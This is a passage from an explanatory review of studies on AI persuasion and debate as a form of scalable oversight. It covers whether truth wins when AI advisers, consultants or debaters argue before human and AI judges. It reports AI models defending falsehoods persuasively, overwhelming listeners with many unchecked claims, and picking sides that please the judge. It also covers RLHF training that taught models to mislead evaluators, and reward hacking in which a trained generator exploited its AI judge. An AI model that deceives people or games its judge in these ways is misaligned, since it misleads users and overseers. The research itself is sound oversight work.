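In the early conversations of the second experiment, people without feedback were less likely to accept the AI's answer when it was wrong, but having resisted it did not make them trust it less later. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people did follow Claude less often after resisting it. The rate fell from 72.6% to 60.5% after they had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Liu's quiz takers may have had more reason to keep track of the AI's errors because, unlike the students, they earned money for correct answers.

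Even with feedback, most students whose adviser had been wrong four times in a row still took its advice on the fifth question, although they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. They rated it about equally likely that the adviser was making honest mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

A good record makes a speaker's next claim more convincing, whether or not that claim is true. In the first experiment, the AI with a perfect record then defended a false answer to 24 of the students, and 96% of them accepted it. A dishonest speaker who can wait therefore has a reason to tell the truth at first.

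### Truth or the speaker's belief

An apparent advantage of truth may actually come from speakers persuading better when they believe what they argue. The fourth reasoning experiment allows a partial test of this, because its human advisers had answered every question themselves before the researchers told them which side to take.

| What the human adviser had to defend | Success rate |
|---|---|
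| A true answer they had chosen themselves | 56% |
| A true answer they had rejected | 74% |
| A false answer they had chosen themselves | 43% |
| A false answer they had rejected | 26% |

Advisers won about as often with an answer they had chosen themselves (50%) as with one they had rejected (48%), which suggests that sincerity was not what mattered. The truth advantage was 48 points among advisers defending an answer they had rejected, but only 13 points, which could be chance, among those defending their own. Advisers did worst when they had to defend an answer they had correctly judged to be false. Jones and colleagues suggest that deliberate deception may be mentally or socially difficult for people.

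That may be so, but the way sides were assigned also complicates the comparison. The adviser always argued against the listener's first answer, and each question had only two answers. An adviser who had rejected the answer they were defending must therefore have initially agreed with the listener. In the 26% group, both had answered correctly, which may mean that the question was easier and the listener harder to persuade. In the 74% group, both had made the same mistake, and an adviser who has just recognized an error may be unusually good at explaining it to someone who still makes it.

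No such comparison is possible for the AI advisers, because on these questions the true answer was also the one the model would have given if simply asked. The advisers might therefore be more persuasive when arguing for whatever their training has led them to say, whether or not it is true. In 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, AI models argued more persuasively for the side they had favoured on contested questions, which makes this a serious possibility. If the same holds for questions of fact, a model that had learned a falsehood in training would defend it as well as other models defend the truth.

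The conspiracy experiments suggest that a model's beliefs do not always have a strong effect on how well it persuades. A model like GPT-4o generally rejects theories such as chemtrails when asked directly, yet it promoted them as effectively as it argued against them. A model also would not necessarily choose to argue for the side it believes. Carro and colleagues also let their models pick which position to defend, after describing a judge who was likely to disagree with them. For example, a model that put duty above revenge might face a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. The models tended to pick the side that would appeal to the judge. A model that tries to please its listener may therefore lose the advantage of arguing for what it believes.

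### How many claims, and how many true ones

Experiments on political opinions can show whether accurate claims persuade people better than inaccurate ones, but they cannot measure a truth advantage for the opinions themselves, because most are neither true nor false. In by far the largest such study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 AI models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. They checked more than 466,000 of the models' factual claims, mostly by automated means.

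The researchers tried eight ways of instructing the models, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. The most effective was to tell the models to provide a lot of facts and evidence, which made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be persuasive did. The instruction asked for high-quality facts, but it made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others.

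Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions. Such an AI would make about 22 factual claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them would be inaccurate. The average AI in the study made 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. The listener would therefore hear about three times as many accurate claims as from the average AI, and about seven times as many inaccurate ones.

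The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Across the whole study, conversations with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims. This is mildly good news, since a persuader gains nothing from a claim being false. But a persuader who checks each claim will make fewer of them and so lose influence.

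*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) points to the same conclusion. The study compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader, including champion debaters who had researched the issues in advance. The AI was more persuasive than all of them. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of factual claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

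These are correlations between a small number of averages, and errors in the fact-checking could have made accurate claims look less important than they were. But listeners' reports also suggest that accuracy mattered little. Listeners were barely more likely to think a speaker had "lied or made things up" when a larger share of its claims were inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05). Their feeling of having learned a lot was also associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

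The listeners had little opportunity to do better. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. That left about 23 seconds per claim, including the time to read it and write replies. This is a Gish gallop, in which a speaker makes too many claims to answer one by one, and there was no opponent to rebut even a few of them.

When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and as briefly as the debaters, it made about 12 claims per conversation and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. Such a limit gives listeners more time for each claim, but there is no evidence yet that they would use the time to separate true claims from false ones, and it may simply make the AI less persuasive for both. In the third conspiracy experiment, instructing the AI to be accurate mainly weakened its arguments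 for false theories, without requiring listeners to check anything.

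## Do human judges get closer to the truth by hearing both sides?

People who talked to a single AI persuader had nobody to tell them which of its claims were false. Courts address this problem by letting the other side respond. When two equally skilled speakers debate, truth has an advantage if judges pick the correct side more than 50% of the time. Several studies since 2022 have measured human judges' accuracy in debates, with results ranging from no benefit to 88% accuracy.

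### Debates that did not help

The first experiments gave judges very little time. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 judges had 90 seconds to answer each question about a story of roughly 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. Fourteen hired writers argued for right and wrong answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations. Judges saw the story alone, the story with both writers' quotations, or the story with both the quotations and the arguments.

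With the story alone, judges were right 62.5% to 70.2% of the time, depending on how the researchers picked the wrong answer. With the quotations, they were right 72.3% to 74.0% of the time. With both the quotations and the arguments, they were right 67.7% to 71.7% of the time. Judges typically took 57 seconds when they had the arguments and 54 seconds when they had only the quotations, so many may have barely read the arguments. Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they ignored the arguments from the start or gave up on them after finding them too misleading.

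One possible reason for the failure was that the writers never replied to each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of rebuttals. The best 16 of an initial 32 judges had up to five minutes for each judgment and could decline to answer. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, 72.8% when they also read the arguments, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. These differences could easily be due to chance. When the researchers raised the penalty for wrong answers, judges declined more often, but the arguments still did not help.

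A rebuttal can be correct but hard for the judge to verify. One question, for example, asked about the main concern of an alien ship. The right answer was that the ship wanted to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one added that these masters were bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged. The writer with the right answer made the strong objection that the story never mentions bounty hunters. But no quotation can prove that something is missing from a story, so the judge had to search the text or take the writer's word for it.

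### Judges who could not see the story

Michael and colleagues did not let judges read any of the story, so the judges had to rely on the debaters. Judges could also ask questions and request more rounds. They were right in 84% of 154 debates between people, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

The difference in accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.04), and the two groups were not perfectly comparable. The researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June, and the mix of participants changed over time. The 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, also had advantages that a jury lacks. Twelve belonged to New York University's debating team, and everyone learned the right answer after each session.

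Some judges were also badly overconfident, which accuracy alone doesn't show. Under the scoring rule, a judge who immediately put 50% on each answer would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, so the consultancy average was worse than an immediate 50/50 guess. The penalty for extra rounds explains some of this, but the rule also penalizes confident mistakes heavily. When judges of human debates said they were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time.

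When GPT-4, a model from 2023, did the arguing, judges did no better with an opponent present. They were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, in which it argued one side alone. An opponent adds little if it cannot find the passage that exposes a falsehood, and GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than people did. In its debates, 35% of what it quoted had already appeared.

Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters a few months later. Their main debater, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument and then picked the one most likely to persuade. Twenty-one judges made 953 judgments about 47 questions without seeing the stories. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% for judges who saw no arguments. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

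The evidence that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate came mainly from a tournament in which 20 AI debaters argued before an AI judge. Debaters that won more often overall also gained more from arguing for the true answer. Khan and colleagues checked the result with human judges by replacing GPT-4 Turbo with two less persuasive models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. Human judges were less accurate with these models, but they were also answering different questions. Their accuracy was about the same with either model, even though AI judges had found one much more persuasive than the other.

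The stronger debaters in this contest used more and longer genuine quotations and invented fewer. They were persuasive partly because they were good at finding evidence in a text. A debater who became more persuasive through charm or flattery might not make judges any more accurate.

### What verified quotations do

In both experiments, software marked genuine quotations, so debaters could leave out unfavorable evidence but could not pass off an invented quotation as real. Khan and colleagues surveyed 16 of their judges, and 81% said they relied mostly on quotations to decide.

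A speaker can mislead a judge with genuine quotations by choosing them selectively. In Michael and colleagues' study, human consultants quoted more new text per round than the two debaters combined (402 characters compared with 362), yet misled judges more often. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and Khan and colleagues found the same problem in 74% of theirs. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to supply the missing passage. When Khan and colleagues' judges got a debate wrong, the most common reason (67% of cases) was that the debater with the true answer had chosen poor quotations.

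The arguments around the quotations may help judges less than the quotations themselves. Khan and colleagues had an AI judge decide debates with arguments only, with quotations only, and with both. The judge was least accurate with arguments only and most accurate with quotations only. Parrish and colleagues' human judges also did slightly better when they saw quotations without arguments. A debater defending a false answer has to explain the text in a way that makes it seem to support that answer, whereas the right passage is often enough to support a true one. Judges who saw only quotations still heard both sides, because each side chose its own quotations.

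Some judges may also be swayed by the number of quotations for an answer, and not only by their content. In Parrish and colleagues' first experiment, each additional quotation for an answer increased the rate at which judges chose it by 4.2 percentage points when they also had the arguments.

### Judges who already had opinions

People often bring firm opinions to a real dispute, unlike judges of an obscure story, who have no reason to prefer either answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19 with 68 judges living in the United States. Half held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptical of those views. GPT-4o argued both sides of each debate over three rounds, using scientific sources the researchers supplied.

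Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 sessions. In another 448 sessions, where judges heard a single consultant, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points both for judges with mainstream views and for sceptics. Consultancy reduced the mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to about 56% but raised the sceptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%. Debate therefore had a clear lead over consultancy only among mainstream judges.

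The detailed results imply that judges chose the consultant's answer in about 84% of sessions when it was true and about 63% when it was false, a truth advantage of 21 points. But judges started with an accuracy of 61.4%, so a consultant whom everyone ignored would have had an advantage of about 23 points (61.4% minus 38.6%). Like the AI persuader in the quiz with money at stake, the consultants added nothing to the advantage that truth already had.

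The judges had some ability to tell good arguments from bad. When a consultant opposed their first answer, they switched 75% of the time if the consultant was right and 51% if the consultant was wrong. They still became less accurate, because consultants opposed 140 right answers and only 83 wrong ones. Consultants arguing for a wrong answer talked judges with mainstream views out of a right one 61% of the time, compared with 39% for sceptics. Perhaps the mainstream judges had adopted their view without ever hearing the case against it.

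Adding an opponent often kept judges from giving up a right answer. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies, which have no opponent.

The experiment was a weaker test of strong opinions than its design suggests. Before the debates, sceptics judged 62.0% of the claims correctly and mainstream judges 64.2%, so a person's general outlook did little to predict whether they would judge a particular claim correctly. For example, someone who distrusts masks might readily accept the correct claim that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical masks, while someone who believes in masks might wrongly reject it.

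### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues tied their questions more closely to what judges already believed. In their October 2026 study, each judge first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. The judge then answered a more specific question on the topic, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and answered the same question again. The researchers collected 507 human judgments across five experiments. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the arguments, in turns of up to 100 words.

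In a debate about American policy in the 1970s, the first debater correctly said that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market, and mentioned Concorde. The second replied that nobody can ban something that does not functionally exist, and that the government had merely given up on unsuccessful research. Anyone who remembered Concorde could tell that the reply was wrong, but other listeners had only the word of two equally confident speakers, because there was no software to verify evidence and the researchers had told participants not to look anything up.

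Of the 92 people who read a debate in the main experiment, 41.3% were right beforehand and 57.6% afterwards. This improvement is significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the final score runs from about 47% to 67%, so that score alone does not show that these judges did better than the 50% expected from guessing. Of the 80 people who questioned a consultant, 51.3% were right before and 48.8% after.

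The two groups therefore started 10 points apart, and some of the debate group's rise may only have made up for a start that was lower by chance. It helps to look separately at people who were right at the start and those who were wrong.

| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

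After a debate, people were about three times as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one, but after a consultancy they were about equally likely to give up either. This comparison does not depend on how many people in each group started out right, so it is better evidence that debate helps than the final scores are.

In two of the other experiments, people also read a debate and answered the same question again before discussing it with anyone. Across these and the main experiment, the accuracy of 324 people rose from 48% to 59%. With that many people, a score of 59% is unlikely to be due to chance. Truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points over the false side in these debates, but the false side still won two times in five.

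People's general beliefs still influenced their answers after debate. Among those who started out believing the false general statement, accuracy on the specific questions rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so they were still wrong more often than right. Consultancy made people more confident but not more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after debate.

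The researchers wrote the statements that participants judged and did not have experts verify them. Claude also had to keep each side consistent with its general statement, whether true or false. The debater with the false answer therefore had to deny that working supersonic aircraft existed, a claim that is easier to disprove than a narrower falsehood about a policy. A debater who could choose which false claim to defend might have won more often.

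### Votes and discussions

Combining judges' votes should improve accuracy if judges are right slightly more often than not. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. With more weight given to confident judges, the groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it, the highest figure for people in the study.

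Majority voting alone would produce a gain of about this size. If each of three judges is right 59% of the time and they make mistakes independently, the majority is right about 63% of the time, though voting can't correct an error that nearly all the judges share. The groups were made up of people from the experiments already described, so their votes are not separate evidence that debate works. Khan and colleagues started with much more accurate judges and gained more, reaching 95% to 98% accuracy when they combined up to six people's judgments and weighted them by confidence.

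Discussion did not help people in the same way. When 127 participants talked in small groups after reading a debate, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Groups do far better on the puzzle about Paul and Linda, perhaps because one member can demonstrate the answer in a few sentences. A member who correctly believes that the United States banned supersonic flights can't demonstrate it that way.

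Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges, and in some panels, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. Every judge in these panels was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, and written instructions gave each copy either the true or the false general belief. The copies read a debate and then discussed it. In panels of three, judges who were alone in holding the correct answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while judges who were alone in holding the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the corresponding rates for minority judges were 16.5% and 8.6%.

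This might mean that falsehoods were more persuasive, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Or the judges with false beliefs may have followed their instructions more stubbornly. In panels that mixed models and personas, minority judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, and in panels of seven the contrast with uniform panels was clearly significant. The main pattern in uniform panels was conformity, with minority judges changing their answers far more often than majority judges, whichever side was right.

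Individual AI judges had mixed results even without instructions about what to believe. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. It was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true answer came first and 27.3% when it came second, so the order of the speeches affected its verdicts more than their content did. The larger models probably knew many of the answers already, so debate had more room to lower their accuracy than to raise it.

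### Is beating a consultant enough?

In all four studies that compared debate with consultancy, human judges were more accurate with debate, at least when the debaters were reasonably skilled. The table converts the judges' accuracy into truth advantages, in percentage points. For the studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, the second column shows how well judges could do without any arguments.

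| Study | Before or without debate | With debate | With consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues (human debaters) | about 0 | 68 | 48 |
| Khan and colleagues | 20 | 76 | 56 |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 26 | 40 | 21 |
| Carro and colleagues (main experiment) | −17 | 15 | −3 |

The two studies with verified quotations found by far the largest advantages. Both also used fictional stories, about which judges had no prior beliefs to unlearn, so the quotations may not be the whole explanation. But the quotations probably matter a great deal, because they stop debaters from making up their own version of the story.

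Debate can beat consultancy even if the false side wins most debates, so the last two columns don't show that truth wins whenever people hear both sides. If judges were right 40% of the time after consultancy and 45% after debate, debate would be better, but judges would still be wrong more often than right. Debate's lead over consultancy measures how much it helps to add an opponent. Only the debate column shows whether truth won, and comparing it with the first column shows how much of truth's advantage came from the debate.

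Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, because a coin toss makes the consultant defend a falsehood half the time. Few people would keep consulting an adviser like that. Let q be the chance that the consultant defends the true answer, and let t and f again be the rates at which the consultant wins with the true and the false answer. The judge's accuracy is then

accuracy = q × t + (1 − q) × (1 − f).

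Michael and colleagues' human consultants persuaded judges about 88% of the time when arguing for the true answer and 40% of the time when arguing for the false one. If they had argued for the true answer 86% of the time instead of half the time, judges would have been right 84% of the time, the same as in the debates. Readers with unlimited time get about 89% of such hard questions right, so a consultant who read the story and honestly gave their own answer would probably have helped judges as much as two debaters did. Judges who knew that the consultant was usually honest would also have been more trusting, which would have made them more accurate still.

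Consultancy is a harsh baseline, but it is a reasonable test of resilience to a dishonest adviser. People may not know how often a very capable AI system tells the truth, and if it always defended falsehoods, and did so as well as these consultants, judges would be right only 60% of the time. The accuracy of a debate does not depend on q, because one of the two speakers always defends the true answer. But the comparison with consultancy is much weaker evidence of whether debate would improve on the advice people normally get.

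Other baselines would answer that question better. In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to argue for. Fabien Roger described this baseline in a 2024 post cited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* includes double consultancy, in which the judge gets a separate case for each answer from speakers who do not reply to each other. Comparing double consultancy with a full debate shows how much rebuttal helps. Parrish and colleagues' second experiment made nearly the same comparison with human judges and found that rebuttals did not help.

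### Long texts but short arguments

In all of these experiments, judges could read every word of the arguments. Khan and colleagues limited a whole debate to 900 words, and Carro and colleagues' debates had at most 600. The judges either could not fully check the source behind the arguments or lacked the knowledge needed to assess them. The experiments therefore cannot show how judges would cope with an argument too long to read, such as a proof of several hundred pages.

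Even the sources were fairly short. Most people could read a 5,000-word story in under half an hour, and only the rules kept the judges from doing so. The debaters had the entire text and still often missed the best quotation. They would presumably miss it more often if it were somewhere in thousands of scientific papers. Khan and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results would hold for disputes that require so much more evidence.

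A short quotation can also settle a question about a story more easily than it can settle many other kinds of question. Michael and colleagues' judges needed very little of the text, because a few passages usually contained what mattered. Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of the debates their judges got wrong, the right answer was hard to prove with quotations. Michael and colleagues expect similar trouble with knowledge that people build from many examples, such as an experienced specialist's intuition. The specialist may be right without being able to point to a small set of facts as proof.

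The dishonest debaters may not have been at their best either. Michael and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater could have winning strategies that their participants never discovered or gave up on too soon. If so, the 84% accuracy partly reflects how inexperienced people are at defending falsehoods about science fiction.

When both debaters argue as well as possible, their arguments may become too complex for the judge to follow. Michael and colleagues hope that judges would then stay unsure rather than confidently choose the wrong answer, but their own judges were often overconfident. In 2020, human debates about physics produced long arguments that both sides knew were wrong, though neither could find the mistake. Michael and colleagues saw no serious problem of this kind in their debates about stories, where a debater who suspected a false claim could reread the passage.

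## Does training speakers to win help truth or exploit the judge?

The people who defended false answers about science fiction had little practice at it, whereas an AI model in training gets many thousands of attempts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Because the algorithm uses only the scores, if an answer won because the judge made a mistake, the model becomes more likely to write answers that lead the judge to make the same mistake. This is judge exploitation, a form of what AI researchers call reward hacking.

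How much training rewards being right depends on the truth advantage. Suppose a speaker chooses its own answers. Let c be the share of them that are correct, and let t and f again be the speaker's success rates with true and false answers. Then

share accepted = c × t + (1 − c) × f.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. A speaker that is right 60% of the time then wins 74% of the time. It can raise its win rate to 78% either by being right 70% of the time or, without learning anything about the subject, by getting the judge to accept 60% of its wrong answers. If it takes the second route, being right ten points more often would then add only three points to its win rate instead of four, because the gain is proportional to the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, which has shrunk from 40 points to 30. Exploiting the judge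 therefore reduces the reward for being right, which can lead to more exploitation.

### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported an early test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained small language models to answer questions about stories and to write programs, using automatic scores that imitated human approval. For the stories, the score came from a second model trained on human ratings of either similar arguments or chatbot answers in general. For the programs, the score depended on passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

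Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after training. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question, with the text in front of them. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could run the code.

| Task and source of the training score | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | Evaluators' overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
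| Stories, ratings of chatbot answers | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training raised the share of answers that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely raised the share that were correct. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance after training. Wrong answers about the stories became more consistent and came with more plausible evidence, some of it invented. Wrong programs became harder to read, but often passed every test the students wrote.

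These results look less general in light of a re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the scoring model was never given the stories, and that the model in training was given only a short opening piece of each, which left out the information needed for roughly 87% of the questions. The model in training could learn almost nothing except how to sound right, because it rarely had the information to answer correctly and the scoring model could hardly have recognized a correct answer.

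Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with the full text and a newer model that was allowed to reason before answering, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the evaluation with people, so nobody knows whether the remaining wrong answers had also become more convincing. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, but it does show what can happen when a speaker has to win without being able to find the truth.

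### What a critic adds before any training

An opponent could make training safer by giving the judge reasons to reject wrong answers, which lowers f. Researchers have mostly tested this with models that weren't specifically trained to debate, because training large models is expensive.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, programming and science. The judges were AI models, most of them weaker than the speakers, and they were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every set. Debate also made judges more accurate than they were when answering alone if the speakers had information the judge lacked. When the judge could see everything and lacked only ability, debate helped a little or not at all.

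The most worrying result came from consultants who could choose which answer to defend. The judge accepted their wrong answers about as often as their right ones, so t − f was close to zero. Training a consultant on those verdicts would barely have rewarded it for being right. When the speaker faced an opponent, the judge rejected far more of the wrong choices, but also slightly more of the right ones.

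*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, examined when a critic helps. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, another copy of the same model, decided whether to agree with the solution and explained why. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own solution with no critic.

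The critic helped in three of the five pairings of speaker and judge. The table shows the change in accuracy, which the researchers published in June, and the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Speakers and judge | Task | Change in judge accuracy with a critic | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | +10.9 points | 100% → 100% |
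| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +10.8 points | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.6 points | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.3 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | +0.6 points | 67% → 53% |

The last two gains could easily be due to chance. In those pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, so it had nothing useful to offer. The judges also checked less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarize its opinion as testimony. In the three successful pairings, the critic was the better classifier and the judge treated its objections as claims to test. Because these two conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, the experiment cannot show which matters more.

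Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When the researchers removed the later rebuttals, the judges in the successful pairings reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases.

The June update in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics, and debate now beat consultancy in five of eight pairings. One of the new successes is doubtful. On a score that gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight, the smaller gpt-oss judge got 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution. The critic had only made up for the accuracy lost by letting the proposer defend itself. In the three successes in the table, the judges also did clearly better with a critic than with the solution alone.

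The update also casts some doubt on how well the judges were checking. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, a measure of how many solutions it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The critic presumably made its mistakes on harder problems, so part of this drop would have happened anyway. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were mostly deferring to a critic who knew more than they did. Such a judge does well as long as its critic is honest, but training the critic to win could make that trust a weakness.

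### Experts who may change their minds

If a weak judge mostly follows the better-informed speakers, it may make sense to have the speakers settle the question themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (presented in July 2026), using 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had initially disagreed. In the debates, each model had to defend its first answer for five rounds. In the new procedure, the models looked for the specific point they disagreed on, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's.

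Judges were right 62.1% of the time after these discussions and 49.2% after debates. With double consultancy, where the experts make separate cases and don't reply to each other, they were right 57.0% of the time, so debate did worse than this on these questions too. With one of the two pairs of experts, the researchers also compared judges of different ability. The weakest judges did 6.3 points better with discussion than with debate, while the two stronger groups did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse. Stronger judges could apparently learn something from watching the experts argue against each other.

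The weakest judges gained because they no longer had much to decide. The experts agreed in at least 96% of cases, and in the two sets of discussions for which the paper reports this, the judge adopted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on whether the experts agreed on the right answer. In each pairing, one expert was right more often. Always taking that expert's first answer would have given 64.6% accuracy, slightly more than the discussions did, but a judge would need a track record to know which expert that was.

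Jiang and colleagues assume the experts honestly try to find the truth, and did not train the experts. Their judges would be a poor source of rewards for training. If a judge accepts whatever two speakers agree on, t and f are both close to one, and speakers who learn to agree on something easy and false will do as well as speakers who are right.

### A generator against a critic

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported in 2024 that training debaters against each other can help a judge. Those debaters argued about stories the judge could not read and had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Two experiments from 2026 instead trained models on mathematics, where the speaker chooses its own answer and the judge can see everything.

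The larger of the two is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI model supplies the scores. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that rate and soon exceeded it.

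In the debates, the model wrote a solution as the generator, then replied to it as the critic. The judge read both and gave eight independent verdicts on whether the final answer was correct. If six of the eight favoured the generator, the generator received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. For comparison, the researchers trained the model with the same judge but no critic. They also trained it directly on the correct answers, which showed roughly how much it could learn. In the debates and the training without a critic, they used the correct answers only for measurement.

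Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The generator had learned to influence the judge in ways unrelated to mathematics, and by 60% of the way through training almost every solution did this. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, accuracy rose more slowly, reached a higher peak and stayed near it.

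| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth.

A gain of two points is small, and the figures come from three training runs without a critic, four with one and a single run on correct answers. The stability matters more, because developers would use an AI judge mainly for tasks whose correct answers they do not know. They could not see when accuracy peaked, so they would not know when to stop training. The researchers measured the judge's reliability with a correlation that is 1 when its verdicts always match the truth and 0 when they are unrelated to it. This correlation fell steadily without a critic and held up for much longer with one.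 Slower training may explain part of the difference, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on writing solutions.

Judge exploitation is hard to prevent partly because models learn it more easily than mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on correct answers, using a fifth of the problems, it did noticeably worse on new problems than on familiar ones. The gap was much smaller when they trained on the judge's scores instead. They argue that this is because a weakness in the judge tends to be the same from one question to the next, while each mathematical skill helps with only some questions.

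The same experiments suggest that incentives matter more than instructions. The researchers told some generators to give wrong answers, but after training these reached about the same peak accuracy as the others, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. The standard critic was told to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training. By the end it hardly ever conceded and behaved just like a critic told to attack.

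### Keeping the critic short

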